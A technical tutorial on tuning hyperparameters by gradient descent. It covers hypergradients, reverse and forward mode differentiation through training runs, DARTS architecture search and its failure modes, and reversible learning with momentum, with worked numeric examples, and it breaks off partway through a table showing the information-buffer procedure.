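# Tuning hyperparameters by gradient descent: hypergradients, differentiation through training, and learned optimisers

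## What a hypergradient is

A hypergradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to the settings of its training run. For each setting, it gives the rate at which the final performance would change if that setting changed slightly. Computing it makes it possible to tune the settings by gradient descent, as training does with the model's parameters, instead of guessing values and trying them out.

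A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and changes them to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. That distance depends on the learning rate, which someone has to choose before training starts. Someone also has to choose the strength of any regularisation (typically a penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples) and how much each training example counts. All of these are hyperparameters, which are training settings that ordinary training does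 not learn.

The standard way to pick hyperparameters is to train several times with different values and keep the model that does best on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Each run yields a single number, so the search becomes impractical when there are many hyperparameters. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, put the limit for the gradient-free methods of the time at 10 to 20 hyperparameters, and Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, still give a figure of about 20. A hypergradient provides one number per hyperparameter from a single run, which makes it feasible to tune thousands of them.

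### A problem inside a problem

Write $w$ for the weights, $z$ for the list of hyperparameters, $L(w, z)$ for the training loss, and $\varphi(w)$ for the outer objective, the quantity that the tuning is meant to lower. Usually $\varphi$ is the trained model's loss on held-out data. Choosing good hyperparameters is then an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_z \; \varphi(w^*(z)), \qquad \text{where} \quad w^*(z) = \arg\min_w L(w, z).$$

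The inner problem is to find the best weights for given hyperparameters. The outer problem is to find hyperparameters whose best weights also perform well on the held-out data. Mathematicians call this nested problem a bilevel program.

The two levels need different data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if they shared the same data, the outer level could choose settings that overfit the training loss. For example, a regularisation penalty on the weights can only worsen the model's fit to its training examples, so tuning the penalty by that fit would always switch it off.

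In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Training runs for some number of steps and stops, and it is more faithful to replace "the best weights" with "the weights this procedure ends up with". In the notation of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, who call the hypergradient a metagradient, training is a repeated map:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z) \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, T-1, \qquad F(z) = \varphi(s_T).$$

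Here $s_t$ is the state of training after $t$ steps. For plain gradient descent the state is just the weights, and $h_t(w, z) = w - \alpha \nabla L(w)$, with the learning rate $\alpha$ as one entry of $z$. Other optimisers can have a larger state. Adam's, for example, also includes running averages of the gradient and of its square. The function $h_t$ has a subscript because each step can use a different batch of examples. Each application of $h_t$ is an inner step, and the whole sequence is inner training. Once the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, $F$ is an ordinary function that maps the hyperparameters to a single number. The hypergradient is its gradient, $\nabla F(z)$, and an outer step moves $z$ a small distance in the opposite direction.

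The two formulations differ in which hyperparameters they can tune. If the training loss has a single minimum and training reaches it exactly, the learning rate affects the path the weights take but not where they end up, so its derivative is zero. Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, list initial values, tolerances and optimiser settings among the hyperparameters that the first formulation cannot tune for this reason. The second formulation can tune them because it includes the training path.

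### The chain rule along a training run

A hyperparameter influences the state $s_{t+1}$ by two routes. It enters the step $h_t$ directly, and it has already influenced $s_t$, the state from which the step starts. Give each route its own matrix of partial derivatives (a Jacobian):

$$A_t = \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial s_t}, \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial z}.$$

With $d$ numbers in the state and $m$ hyperparameters, $A_t$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $B_t$ is $d \times m$. The chain rule adds the two routes:

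$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{dz} = A_t \frac{ds_t}{dz} + B_t.$$

Suppose that the starting state does not depend on $z$, so that $ds_0/dz = 0$. Substituting the formula into itself, from the last step back to the first, and multiplying by the gradient of the outer objective (written as a row) gives

$$\nabla F(z) = \nabla \varphi(s_T) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{T-1} A_{T-2} \cdots A_{t+1} \, B_t.$$

The sum has one term per inner step. In the term for step $t$, $B_t$ measures how a change in the hyperparameters directly changes the state that step produces, the $A$ matrices carry that change through the later steps, and $\nabla \varphi(s_T)$ converts the resulting change in the final state into a change in the held-out loss. The last step's term has no $A$ matrices and is just $\nabla \varphi(s_T) B_{T-1}$. If the hyperparameters also set the initial weights, the sum includes the term $\nabla \varphi(s_T)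 A_{T-1} \cdots A_0 \, ds_0/dz$. If they enter the outer objective directly, it also includes the partial derivative $\partial \varphi / \partial z$.

### Reverse mode and forward mode

Matrix products come out the same whichever end the multiplication starts from, but the amount of work can differ enormously.

Reverse mode starts from the final loss. Set $a_T = \nabla \varphi(s_T)$ and $g = 0$, then go back through the run, for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$:

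$$g \leftarrow g + a_{t+1} B_t, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1} A_t.$$

At the end, $g$ is the hypergradient. The row vector $a_t$ is the derivative of the outcome with respect to the state after $t$ steps. This procedure is backpropagation, the algorithm that computes ordinary gradients in neural networks, with inner steps in place of layers.

Forward mode starts from the hyperparameters. Set $Z_0 = 0$ and update a $d \times m$ matrix alongside training, multiplying by the gradient of the outer objective only once, at the end:

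$$Z_{t+1} = A_t Z_t + B_t, \qquad \nabla F(z) = \nabla \varphi(s_T) \, Z_T.$$

Neither mode has to build $A_t$ or $B_t$, because automatic differentiation computes the product of a Jacobian with a vector directly. It does this by breaking a program into elementary operations and applying the chain rule to each. One such product takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function itself. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, the multiple is about three in either mode. Maclaurin and colleagues put it at two for reverse mode.

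Reverse mode and forward mode differ in how their compute grows with the number of hyperparameters, $m$. In reverse mode, the single product $a_{t+1} B_t$ gives the entries for all $m$ hyperparameters at once, so the backward pass takes a small multiple of the training run's compute whether $z$ contains one learning rate or a million example weights. Forward mode has to update every column of $Z_t$ at every step, with one column per hyperparameter, so a million hyperparameters would take roughly as much compute as a million training runs.

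Reverse mode's drawback is that it needs a lot of memory. $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on $s_t$, so the backward pass needs every state, in reverse order, whereas ordinary training keeps only the last. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a network whose weights fill about a gigabyte and which takes tens of thousands of steps to train; storing that trajectory takes tens of terabytes. Handing the whole training program to automatic differentiation as one function takes even more memory, because the software also keeps the intermediate results inside every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this needs terabytes even for MNIST, a toy dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

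Forward mode can discard each state as soon as it has computed the next one. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) compare the two modes on a network with $k$ weights, trained for $T$ steps, with only a learning rate and a momentum coefficient to tune. Both modes take time proportional to $Tk$, but reverse mode needs memory proportional to $Tk$ and forward mode only to $k$. Forward mode is therefore the better choice for a handful of hyperparameters, but it is impractical for thousands, which leaves reverse mode and the problem of storing the trajectory.

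### Two steps by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 1, and we train it for two steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. Both levels use the same loss, $w^2/2$, which would be a mistake in real tuning but keeps the arithmetic short. The gradient of the loss is $w$, so each step is $h(w, \alpha) = w - \alpha w = (1 - \alpha) w$. Its derivative is $A = 1 - \alpha = 0.9$ with respect to the weight and $B_t = -w_t$ with respect to the learning rate.

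| Inner step | Weight before | Weight after | $A_t$ | $B_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| $t = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The final loss is $F(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^4/2 = 0.328$. This example is small enough to differentiate directly, so we know the target hypergradient is $F'(\alpha) = -2(1-\alpha)^3 = -1.458$.

Reverse mode starts with the derivative of the final loss, $a_2 = w_2 = 0.81$. The second step contributes $0.81 \times (-0.9) = -0.729$. Passing the derivative back through that step gives $a_1 = 0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.729$, and the first step contributes $0.729 \times (-1) = -0.729$. The two contributions sum to −1.458.

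Forward mode starts with $Z_0 = 0$ and computes $Z_1 = 0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ and $Z_2 = 0.9 \times (-1) - 0.9 = -1.8$. Multiplying $Z_2$ by the derivative of the final loss, $0.81$, gives $0.81 \times (-1.8) = -1.458$ again.

The negative sign means a larger learning rate would have lowered the final loss. An outer step of size 0.1 raises $\alpha$ from 0.1 to about 0.246, and rerunning the two inner steps with that value lowers the final loss from 0.328 to 0.162.

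Suppose that each inner step has its own learning rate. Reverse mode has already computed both derivatives, which are the two contributions of −0.729 before they are added. Forward mode needs a second column. The example is also a useful test for code. The reverse-mode listing printed by Franceschi and colleagues stops one step early and, followed literally, returns −0.729 for the single learning rate instead of −1.458, although the formula in their text is correct.

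### Hessian-vector products

For gradient descent the matrix that carries a nudge from one step to the next is

$$A_t = I - \alpha H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $w_t$. (In the example the Hessian of $w^2/2$ is 1, hence $A = 1 - 0.1$.) A hypergradient therefore involves second derivatives even though the training itself uses only first derivatives. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, about four terabytes at ordinary precision, for every inner step.

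Both modes, however, need only the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$, and that requires no Hessian. The trick, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, is to take the gradient, form its dot product with $v$, and differentiate the resulting number once more:

$$H v = \nabla_w \big( \nabla L(w) \cdot v \big).$$

For $L = w_1^2 w_2$, the gradient is $(2 w_1 w_2, \, w_1^2)$. Its dot product with $v = (1, 0)$ is $2 w_1 w_2$, whose gradient is $(2 w_2, \, 2 w_1)$, which is the first column of the Hessian. A cruder alternative is to evaluate the gradient of $L$ at two points slightly to either side of $w$ along $v$, then divide the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the points.

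Software can apply the two differentiations in different orders. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) reports that all the orders take the same time up to a constant, and that forward mode applied on top of reverse mode uses slightly less memory. A 2024 benchmark on the ICLR conference's blog track timed the product on three standard networks for images and text. With JAX, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With the PyTorch library, it took four to five times as long for two of the three networks, possibly because the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler there.

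Some methods avoid even this computation by setting the Hessian to zero, so that every $A_t$ becomes the identity. Sanu and colleagues do this in runs that start with only one or two inner steps. In the two-step example, the shortcut gives −1.539 instead of −1.458, an error of under 6 per cent. Over fifty steps of the same example, the sign is still right but the estimate is about 35 times too large, because the shortcut leaves out how much the later steps shrink the effect of an early change.

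### Origins

The first hypergradients were computed at the end of training and used to tune regularisation. *Adaptive regularization* (Hansen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 1994) tuned penalties on the weights by gradient descent on an algebraic estimate of the test error. *Design and regularization of neural networks* (Larsen, Hansen and colleagues, 1996) used held-out data instead, with a formula containing the inverse Hessian at the trained weights. On simulated linear problems with a separate penalty for each of ten weights, tuning improved the model in 96 per cent of 5,000 repetitions. *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (Bengio, 2000) handled training losses that are quadratic in the weights by backpropagating through the matrix factorisation used to solve for the weights, and derived a formula for more general losses from the implicit function theorem. These methods all relied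 on conditions that hold at a minimum of the training loss. *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* (Domke, 2012) dropped that requirement by differentiating through a fixed number of optimisation steps, although its inner loop computed a prediction, such as a cleaned-up image, and did not train a model. In 2015 Maclaurin and colleagues differentiated through entire training runs, reconstructing the trajectory backwards to save memory, and tuned 800 learning rates for a run of 100 steps. Franceschi and colleagues added forward mode in 2017. In a separate line of work, which began in 2016, the entries of $z$ are the parameters of a learned optimiser, usually a small neural network that replaces an update rule such as Adam.

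## Choosing what to tune and the objective to tune it for

Whether a hypergradient is worth computing depends mainly on the number of hyperparameters, because gradient-free search gets only one number from each full training run. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 20 hyperparameters would take about a million runs. Methods that fit a statistical model to past results need far fewer, but Sanu and colleagues point out that the number of runs still grows rapidly as hyperparameters are added.

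Computing a hypergradient, however, requires making the whole training program differentiable and spending extra compute on the backward pass. The hypergradient also gives only the slope at the current values, so it can't show whether there is a better region elsewhere. For a handful of hyperparameters, gradient-free search is usually easier.

### Tuning a handful of settings

The simplest methods are grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values, and random search, which draws each value at random. Random search tends to do better when only a few hyperparameters matter, because it tests more values of each one. Nine runs on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random runs test nine. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still treats random search as the baseline that any new method has to beat. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model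 to the results so far and uses it to pick the next values to try.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million weights. Each method was run with three random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run and five minutes per trial. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode a byte of held-out text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

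| Method | Best score (mean of three seeds) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model editing the training code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES combined with a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it towards the ones that did well. The difference between TPE and the code-editing model is far smaller than the variation between seeds, but random search did clearly worse, with more than half its trials failing because they ran out of memory. None of the nine methods used hypergradients, which would have suited the task badly. Several of the 14 hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, are discrete, and the derivative of the loss doesn't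 show whether a configuration will fit in memory.

Developers can typically train the largest models only once, so they cannot tune them by repeated trials. Instead, they tune a small model and carry the settings over, which *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) presents as the solution to the prohibitive cost of tuning at scale. The settings need rescaling because Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the same learning rate causes a larger change in the output of a layer that sums over more inputs. Among other adjustments, μP (maximal update parametrisation) compensates by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the factor by which the width has grown. For example, a rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096. In 2021 Yang and colleagues used μP to carry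 settings from a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7 per cent of the compute needed for one run of the large model, according to *σTransfer* (2026).

Transfer has limits. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) lists architecture, batch size and training length among the choices that may not carry over, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate even under μP. Why transfer works is also disputed. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) finds that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, after which weight decay (shrinking the weights a little at every step) is mainly responsible for the transfer. Anyone who computes hypergradients on a small model because the large one would take too much compute still has to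 transfer the tuned values to the large model.

### Making a setting differentiable

Gradient descent on a raw hyperparameter can produce impossible values. In the two-step example of the previous section, the learning rate was 0.1 and the hypergradient −1.458. With the opposite sign, an outer step of size 0.1 would have made the learning rate −0.046, and training would then have climbed the loss. The usual remedy is to write the learning rate as $\alpha = e^u$ and tune $u$, which can take any value. The chain rule gives

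$$\frac{dF}{du} = \alpha \frac{dF}{d\alpha},$$

or −0.1458 in the example. Each outer step now multiplies $\alpha$ by a positive factor, which suits a quantity whose plausible values span several orders of magnitude. Ferreira and colleagues also searched their learning rates on a logarithmic scale.

The softplus form, $\alpha = \log(1 + e^u)$, behaves like the exponential when $\alpha$ is small but like $u$ itself when $\alpha$ is large, so a big outer step is less likely to make the value explode. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, keeps a quantity between 0 and 1. Projection instead moves any value that leaves the permitted range back to the nearest allowed one. Zhou and colleagues use squares, penalising each weight $w_i$ by $(\lambda_i w_i)^2$, which is never negative whatever the sign of $\lambda_i$. But the derivative with respect to $\lambda_i$ is zero at $\lambda_i = 0$, so a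 penalty that starts at exactly zero stays there.

A choice between two kinds of layer has no derivative. Continuous relaxation replaces it with a blend of the options, whose proportions gradient descent can tune. Maclaurin and colleagues did this in 2015 with ten networks, each of which learned to read a different alphabet. Five of the alphabets were copies of the other five, rotated by 90 degrees. For each pair of networks and each layer, they tuned the strength of a penalty that pulled the two networks' weights together, rather than deciding outright which networks should share which layers. With the tuned penalties, all ten networks partly shared their lowest layer, and the networks for each alphabet and its rotated copy had their top layers tied together.

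### DARTS and its collapse

The best-known relaxation is differentiable architecture search, or DARTS. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, built image classifiers by stacking copies of a small network called a cell and used gradients to design the cell. Each connection inside it could carry one of eight operations. These included several convolutions (filters with trainable weights), two kinds of pooling, a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. During the search, every connection computes all eight and adds them up in proportions set by a softmax:

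$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{a_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{a_{o'}}} \, o(x).$$

The numbers $a_o$ are the hyperparameters. With three operations and every $a_o$ at zero, each operation makes up a third of the mixture. Raising one $a_o$ to 1 increases that operation's share to 58 per cent and reduces the others to 21 per cent each.

The search alternates between a step on the weights, using training data, and a step on $a$, using held-out data. Its hypergradient takes account of a single inner step of size $\xi$:

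$$\nabla_a L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a), \; a\big).$$

A version that needs less computation sets $\xi = 0$ and ignores the effect of $a$ on the weights. The paper shows how large the resulting error can be with two toy losses, $L_{\text{train}} = (w-a)^2$ and $L_{\text{val}} = aw - 2a + 1$. The best weight is $w = a$, so the outer objective is $(a-1)^2$ and the right answer is $a = 1$. With $\xi = 0$ the derivative with respect to $a$ is $w - 2$, and the search settles at $a = w = 2$, where the held-out loss is 1 instead of 0. With one inner step it settles at $a = 2/(1+2\xi)$, which is 1.67 for $\xi = 0.1$ and exactly 1 for $\xi = 0.5$, the step size that solves this inner problem in a single step.

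At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the two strongest operations entering each node, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the 2018 version reached a test error of 2.76 per cent after searching for a few GPU-days. The best network from an evolutionary search reached 2.55 per cent, but that search took 3,150 GPU-days.

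DARTS proved fragile. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, tested it on four simplified sets of operations and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, skip connections filled almost every position for three of the four sets. In the fourth set, the only alternative to a convolution was random noise, and the search picked noise for five of the eight positions. A random search beat DARTS on 9 of the 12 combinations of operation set and dataset.

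The optimisation kept reducing the held-out error of the mixed network, but that is not the network anybody will use. *DARTS-* (2020) points out that skip connections help gradients flow through a deep network, so they make the mixed network easier to train whether or not they belong in the final one. They also have no weights to learn, which gives them an advantage early in the search, when the convolutions are still untrained. *Fair DARTS* (2019) adds that the softmax makes the operations compete, so a convolution loses its share of the mixture even when it works best alongside a skip connection.

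Rounding the mixture to a single operation does further damage, especially where the held-out loss curves sharply as $a$ changes. Zela and colleagues measured this curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to $a$. Across 24 architectures from one of their search spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error.

Their first remedy, stopping the search when the curvature rose quickly, improved the average result on all 12 combinations and in one case cut the test error from 9.88 to 2.80 per cent. Their second was to run the search with several strengths of weight penalty and keep the best architecture, which beat random search on 8 of the 12. *DARTS+* (2019) also recommends early stopping, after finding that changes to the learning rate, the data split or dropout only delayed the collapse. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable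 Architecture Search* (2022) removes skip connections from the search and puts them back afterwards. The problem has persisted despite these fixes, and *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) proposes another, which steers the search towards flatter regions.

### Which loss to tune for

The outer objective has to change smoothly with the weights. Accuracy changes only in jumps, when the prediction for an example flips, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Tuning therefore uses a loss even when the goal is high accuracy.

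The objective can be the loss at the end of training or the average over the run, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varphi(s_t)$. To differentiate the average, reverse mode only has to add the gradient of each step's term when the backward pass reaches that step. In the two-step example, the average gives a hypergradient of −1.179, against −1.458 for the final loss. The two objectives can favour different schedules. Keeping the learning rate high until late in the run can produce the best final model but leave the loss high for most of training, which raises the average. The final loss is the natural choice when the length of the run is fixed. The average makes more sense when someone might stop the run early or when the goal is to learn quickly.

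Regularisation strengths need a held-out loss, but the training loss can be the better choice for a learning-rate schedule. A schedule tuned on held-out loss may act as a regulariser, shrinking the steps to almost nothing before the network starts to memorise its examples, instead of minimising the training loss efficiently. Maclaurin and colleagues tuned their schedules on training loss for this reason. Doing so also leaves the held-out data free for tuning other hyperparameters. The difference between the two losses mostly disappears when training passes over the data only once, because the loss on each new batch then comes from examples the model has never seen.

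### Overfitting the held-out set

Tuning thousands of hyperparameters on a held-out set can overfit it, just as training can overfit the training set. Maclaurin and colleagues suggest the number of held-out examples as a rough guide to how many hyperparameters one can usefully tune. Tuning more than that can still help. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 held-out images to tune a weight for each of 8,000 training images, half of which had wrong labels. Even the standard method they compared against raised a simple classifier's test accuracy from 81.5 to 84.8 per cent.

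Their 2026 analysis asks how far a computed hypergradient $\hat g$ is from $g$, the exact hypergradient averaged over all the datasets and splits one might have drawn. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}\hat g\|^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat g - g\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

Bias comes from the approximations in the calculation, such as stopping inner training early. Variance comes from the luck of which examples landed in which set. For hypergradients computed by differentiating through training, Zhou and colleagues bound the variance by

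$$2M^2 \left( \frac{(1 + L/\mu)^2}{m_{\text{train}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{val}}} \right),$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{val}}$ are the numbers of training and held-out examples, $M$ limits how fast the losses change, $L$ limits how fast their gradients change, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the training loss. The number of inner steps does not appear, so longer inner training reduces the bias but not this bound. With 8,000 training and 2,000 held-out examples, the two terms are equal if $L = \mu$. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, the training term is 30 times larger, and moving examples from the training set to the held-out set would raise the bound. The proof requires a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have, and the number of hyperparameters does not appear explicitly, so the result does not replace the rule of thumb.

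As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the data in several ways and averaging the hypergradients. They divide the variance bound by the number of splits, which is too optimistic because the splits reuse the same examples and so aren't independent. Averaging removes the variation caused by the choice of split, but the variation from the original sample remains.

In one experiment they tuned a separate penalty for every weight of a linear classifier. On a heart-disease dataset with only 100 examples for training and tuning, the standard method's test accuracy fell from 82.0 to 71.2 per cent as the number of inner steps rose from 64 to 256. On a larger dataset, the same increase raised accuracy from 90.6 to 95.5 per cent. A version that averages over five splits and updates the hyperparameters after every inner step reached 84.7 per cent on the heart-disease dataset and 97.7 per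 cent on the larger one. These figures don't show how much each of the two changes contributed, but using just one split gave the worst test loss on the two datasets where they varied the number. Adding splits stopped helping at about 20 on one of these datasets and 80 on the other, and they recommend using 5 or 10. Their results on learning from very few images are less reliable, since the table gives identical figures for two different methods in all four tests with the larger network.

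Held-out loss cannot reveal this kind of overfitting, because tuning directly reduces it. Zela and colleagues demonstrated this on a search space with only 81 architectures, all of which they had already trained and tested. DARTS came close to finding the best one, but from about epoch 40 the architectures it chose got worse on the test set, while the mixed network's held-out error did not. Measuring the result therefore requires a third set of data that is not used for training, tuning, deciding when to stop tuning, or choosing which of several attempts to keep. Liu and colleagues ran their search four times, chose among the four resulting cells by held-out performance, and used the test set only for the final network.

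## Running training backwards to get the exact gradient

In their 2015 paper, Maclaurin and colleagues ran training backwards to avoid storing the trajectory that reverse mode needs. Starting from the trained model, their program recovers the previous state, uses it to update the hypergradient, and repeats this until it reaches the initial weights. The recovered states match the originals bit for bit, so the hypergradient is the same as if they had been stored.

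### Undoing a training step

Plain gradient descent is hard to undo. A step computes $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla L(w_t)$, and reversing it means adding $\alpha \nabla L(w_t)$ back to $w_{t+1}$. But that gradient depends on $w_t$, which is unknown, and for a neural network there is no formula for $w_t$.

Momentum gets around this. It is a common addition to gradient descent in which the weights move with a velocity $v$ that builds up over many steps:

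$$v_{t+1} = \gamma_t v_t - (1-\gamma_t)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{where} \quad g_t = \nabla_w L_t(w_t, \theta).$$

The momentum coefficient $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the velocity survives each step. $L_t$ is the loss on the batch for step $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the hyperparameters that act through the training loss, such as penalties or example weights. The new state includes the velocity that has just moved the weights, so the program can undo the move first, then compute the gradient at the recovered weights, and finally recover the old velocity:

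$$w_t = w_{t+1} - \alpha_t v_{t+1}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_w L_t(w_t, \theta), \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma_t)\, g_t}{\gamma_t}.$$

Each reverse step takes one gradient evaluation, on the same batch as the original step. The last formula divides by $\gamma_t$, so it fails at $\gamma_t = 0$, which is plain gradient descent. St. Jules (2017) also notes this restriction in *Experiments With Scalable Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Neural Networks*, a master's research paper that re-derives the method.

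### The backward pass

Let $F$ be the outer objective at the end of training, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be its derivatives with respect to $w_t$ and $v_t$. Together they form the vector $a_t$ of ordinary reverse mode. The outer objective depends on the final weights but not on the final velocity, so the pass starts with $p_T = \nabla \varphi(w_T)$ and $q_T = 0$.

The velocity $v_{t+1}$ affects the outcome both by moving the weights in the current step and by carrying over into the next one. Adding the two effects gives its total influence:

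$$u_t = q_{t+1} + \alpha_t\, p_{t+1}.$$

The other derivatives follow from the two update formulas. For the hyperparameters they are

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha_t} = p_{t+1} \cdot v_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dF}{d\gamma_t} = u_t \cdot (v_t + g_t), \qquad \frac{dF}{d\theta} \leftarrow \frac{dF}{d\theta} - (1-\gamma_t)\, \nabla_\theta (u_t \cdot g_t),$$

and for the state before the step

$$p_t = p_{t+1} - (1-\gamma_t)\, H_t u_t, \qquad q_t = \gamma_t u_t.$$

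In the formula for $\theta$, the derivative treats $u_t$ and $w_t$ as constants. $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $w_t$. The program can compute both the Hessian-vector product and the term for $\theta$ by differentiating the single number $u_t \cdot g_t$ with respect to $w$ and $\theta$.

At the end of the pass, $p_0$ is the gradient with respect to the initial weights, so it also gives the gradient for anything that determines those weights. For example, if the initial weights are random numbers $\varepsilon$ multiplied by a scale $\sigma$, then $dF/d\sigma = p_0 \cdot \varepsilon$.

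The listings in the 2015 paper use the same subscript for the velocity before and after a step. Code that overwrites the weights and velocity in place, which seems to be the intent, gives the right answer. But read literally, the line for the momentum coefficient uses the new velocity instead of the old one. St. Jules corrected the subscripts.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1 with zero velocity and training runs for two steps with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$. The inner and outer losses are both $w^2/2$, so the gradient is $w$ and the Hessian is 1.

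| Inner step | Weight before | Velocity after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| $t = 1$ | 0.75 | −0.625 | 0.4375 |

The backward pass needs only the last row's weight and velocity, 0.4375 and −0.625. It first recovers the earlier weight, $0.4375 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.75$. The gradient at that weight is also 0.75, so the earlier velocity is $(-0.625 + 0.5 \times 0.75)/0.5 = -0.5$. With $p_2 = 0.4375$ and $q_2 = 0$, the formulas give $u_1 = 0.219$, $p_1 = 0.328$ and $q_1 = 0.109$. A second reverse step recovers the starting weight of 1 and the starting velocity of 0.

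| Reverse step | $u_t$ | $dF/d\alpha_t$ | $dF/d\gamma_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 1$ | 0.219 | −0.273 | 0.055 |
| $t = 0$ | 0.273 | −0.164 | 0.273 |

For a single learning rate and a single momentum coefficient, the totals are −0.4375 and 0.328, which match the values from differentiating the final loss directly. Following the printed listing literally gives 0.164 for the momentum coefficient, half the correct value.

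### Why rounding ruins the reversal

On a real computer, this procedure fails after enough steps because multiplying the velocity by a number below 1 destroys information. Suppose the computer stores velocities as whole numbers and $\gamma = 0.9$. The velocities 1235 and 1236 become 1111.5 and 1112.4, which both round to 1112, so the original velocity cannot be recovered from the new state.

Each reverse step then magnifies the error, because dividing the velocity by 0.9 also divides any error in it by 0.9. After 100 steps the error is about 38,000 times larger, and after 350 steps about $10^{16}$ times, so an error in the last digit of a 64-bit number becomes as large as the number itself. The wrong velocity also produces wrong weights, and the program then computes gradients at those wrong weights. In a run of 2,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.95$, St. Jules found that reversal without any correction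 visibly departed from the true path after about 100 reverse steps, much sooner than division by $\gamma$ alone would cause with 64-bit numbers.

Floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, do not help. They merely shift the loss from the multiplication to the addition that follows it. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would avoid the loss, but the weights would then behave like a ball rolling without friction and never settle. (This comparison applies to the version of momentum that adds the full gradient. In the version above, $\gamma = 1$ would switch the gradient off.)

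Maclaurin and colleagues point out that optimisation is inherently hard to reverse. Ideally, training takes every starting point to the same optimum, so the optimum alone is not enough to work out where a run began. An exact reversal therefore has to store the information that training discards, and the practical problem is to do so in as little memory as possible.

### The information buffer

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, each multiplication drops one binary digit, and the program can simply save it. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is less than one digit per step on average, so saving whole digits would be wasteful. The solution is to write $\gamma$ as a ratio of whole numbers, $n/d$, and to keep a second whole number, the information buffer, alongside each velocity. Here is the procedure for the velocity 1234, the ratio 9/10 and an empty buffer:

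| Operation | Buffer | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1234 |
| Multiply the buffer by 10 to make room for a digit | 0 | 1234 |
| Add the remainder of the velocity on division by 10 | 4 | 1234 |
| Divide the velocity by 10, dropping the remainder | 4 | 123 |
| Multiply the velocity by 9 | 4 | 1107 |
| Add to the velocity the remainder of the buffer on division by 9 | 4 | 1111 |
| Divide the buffer by 9, dropping the remainder | 0 | 1111 |

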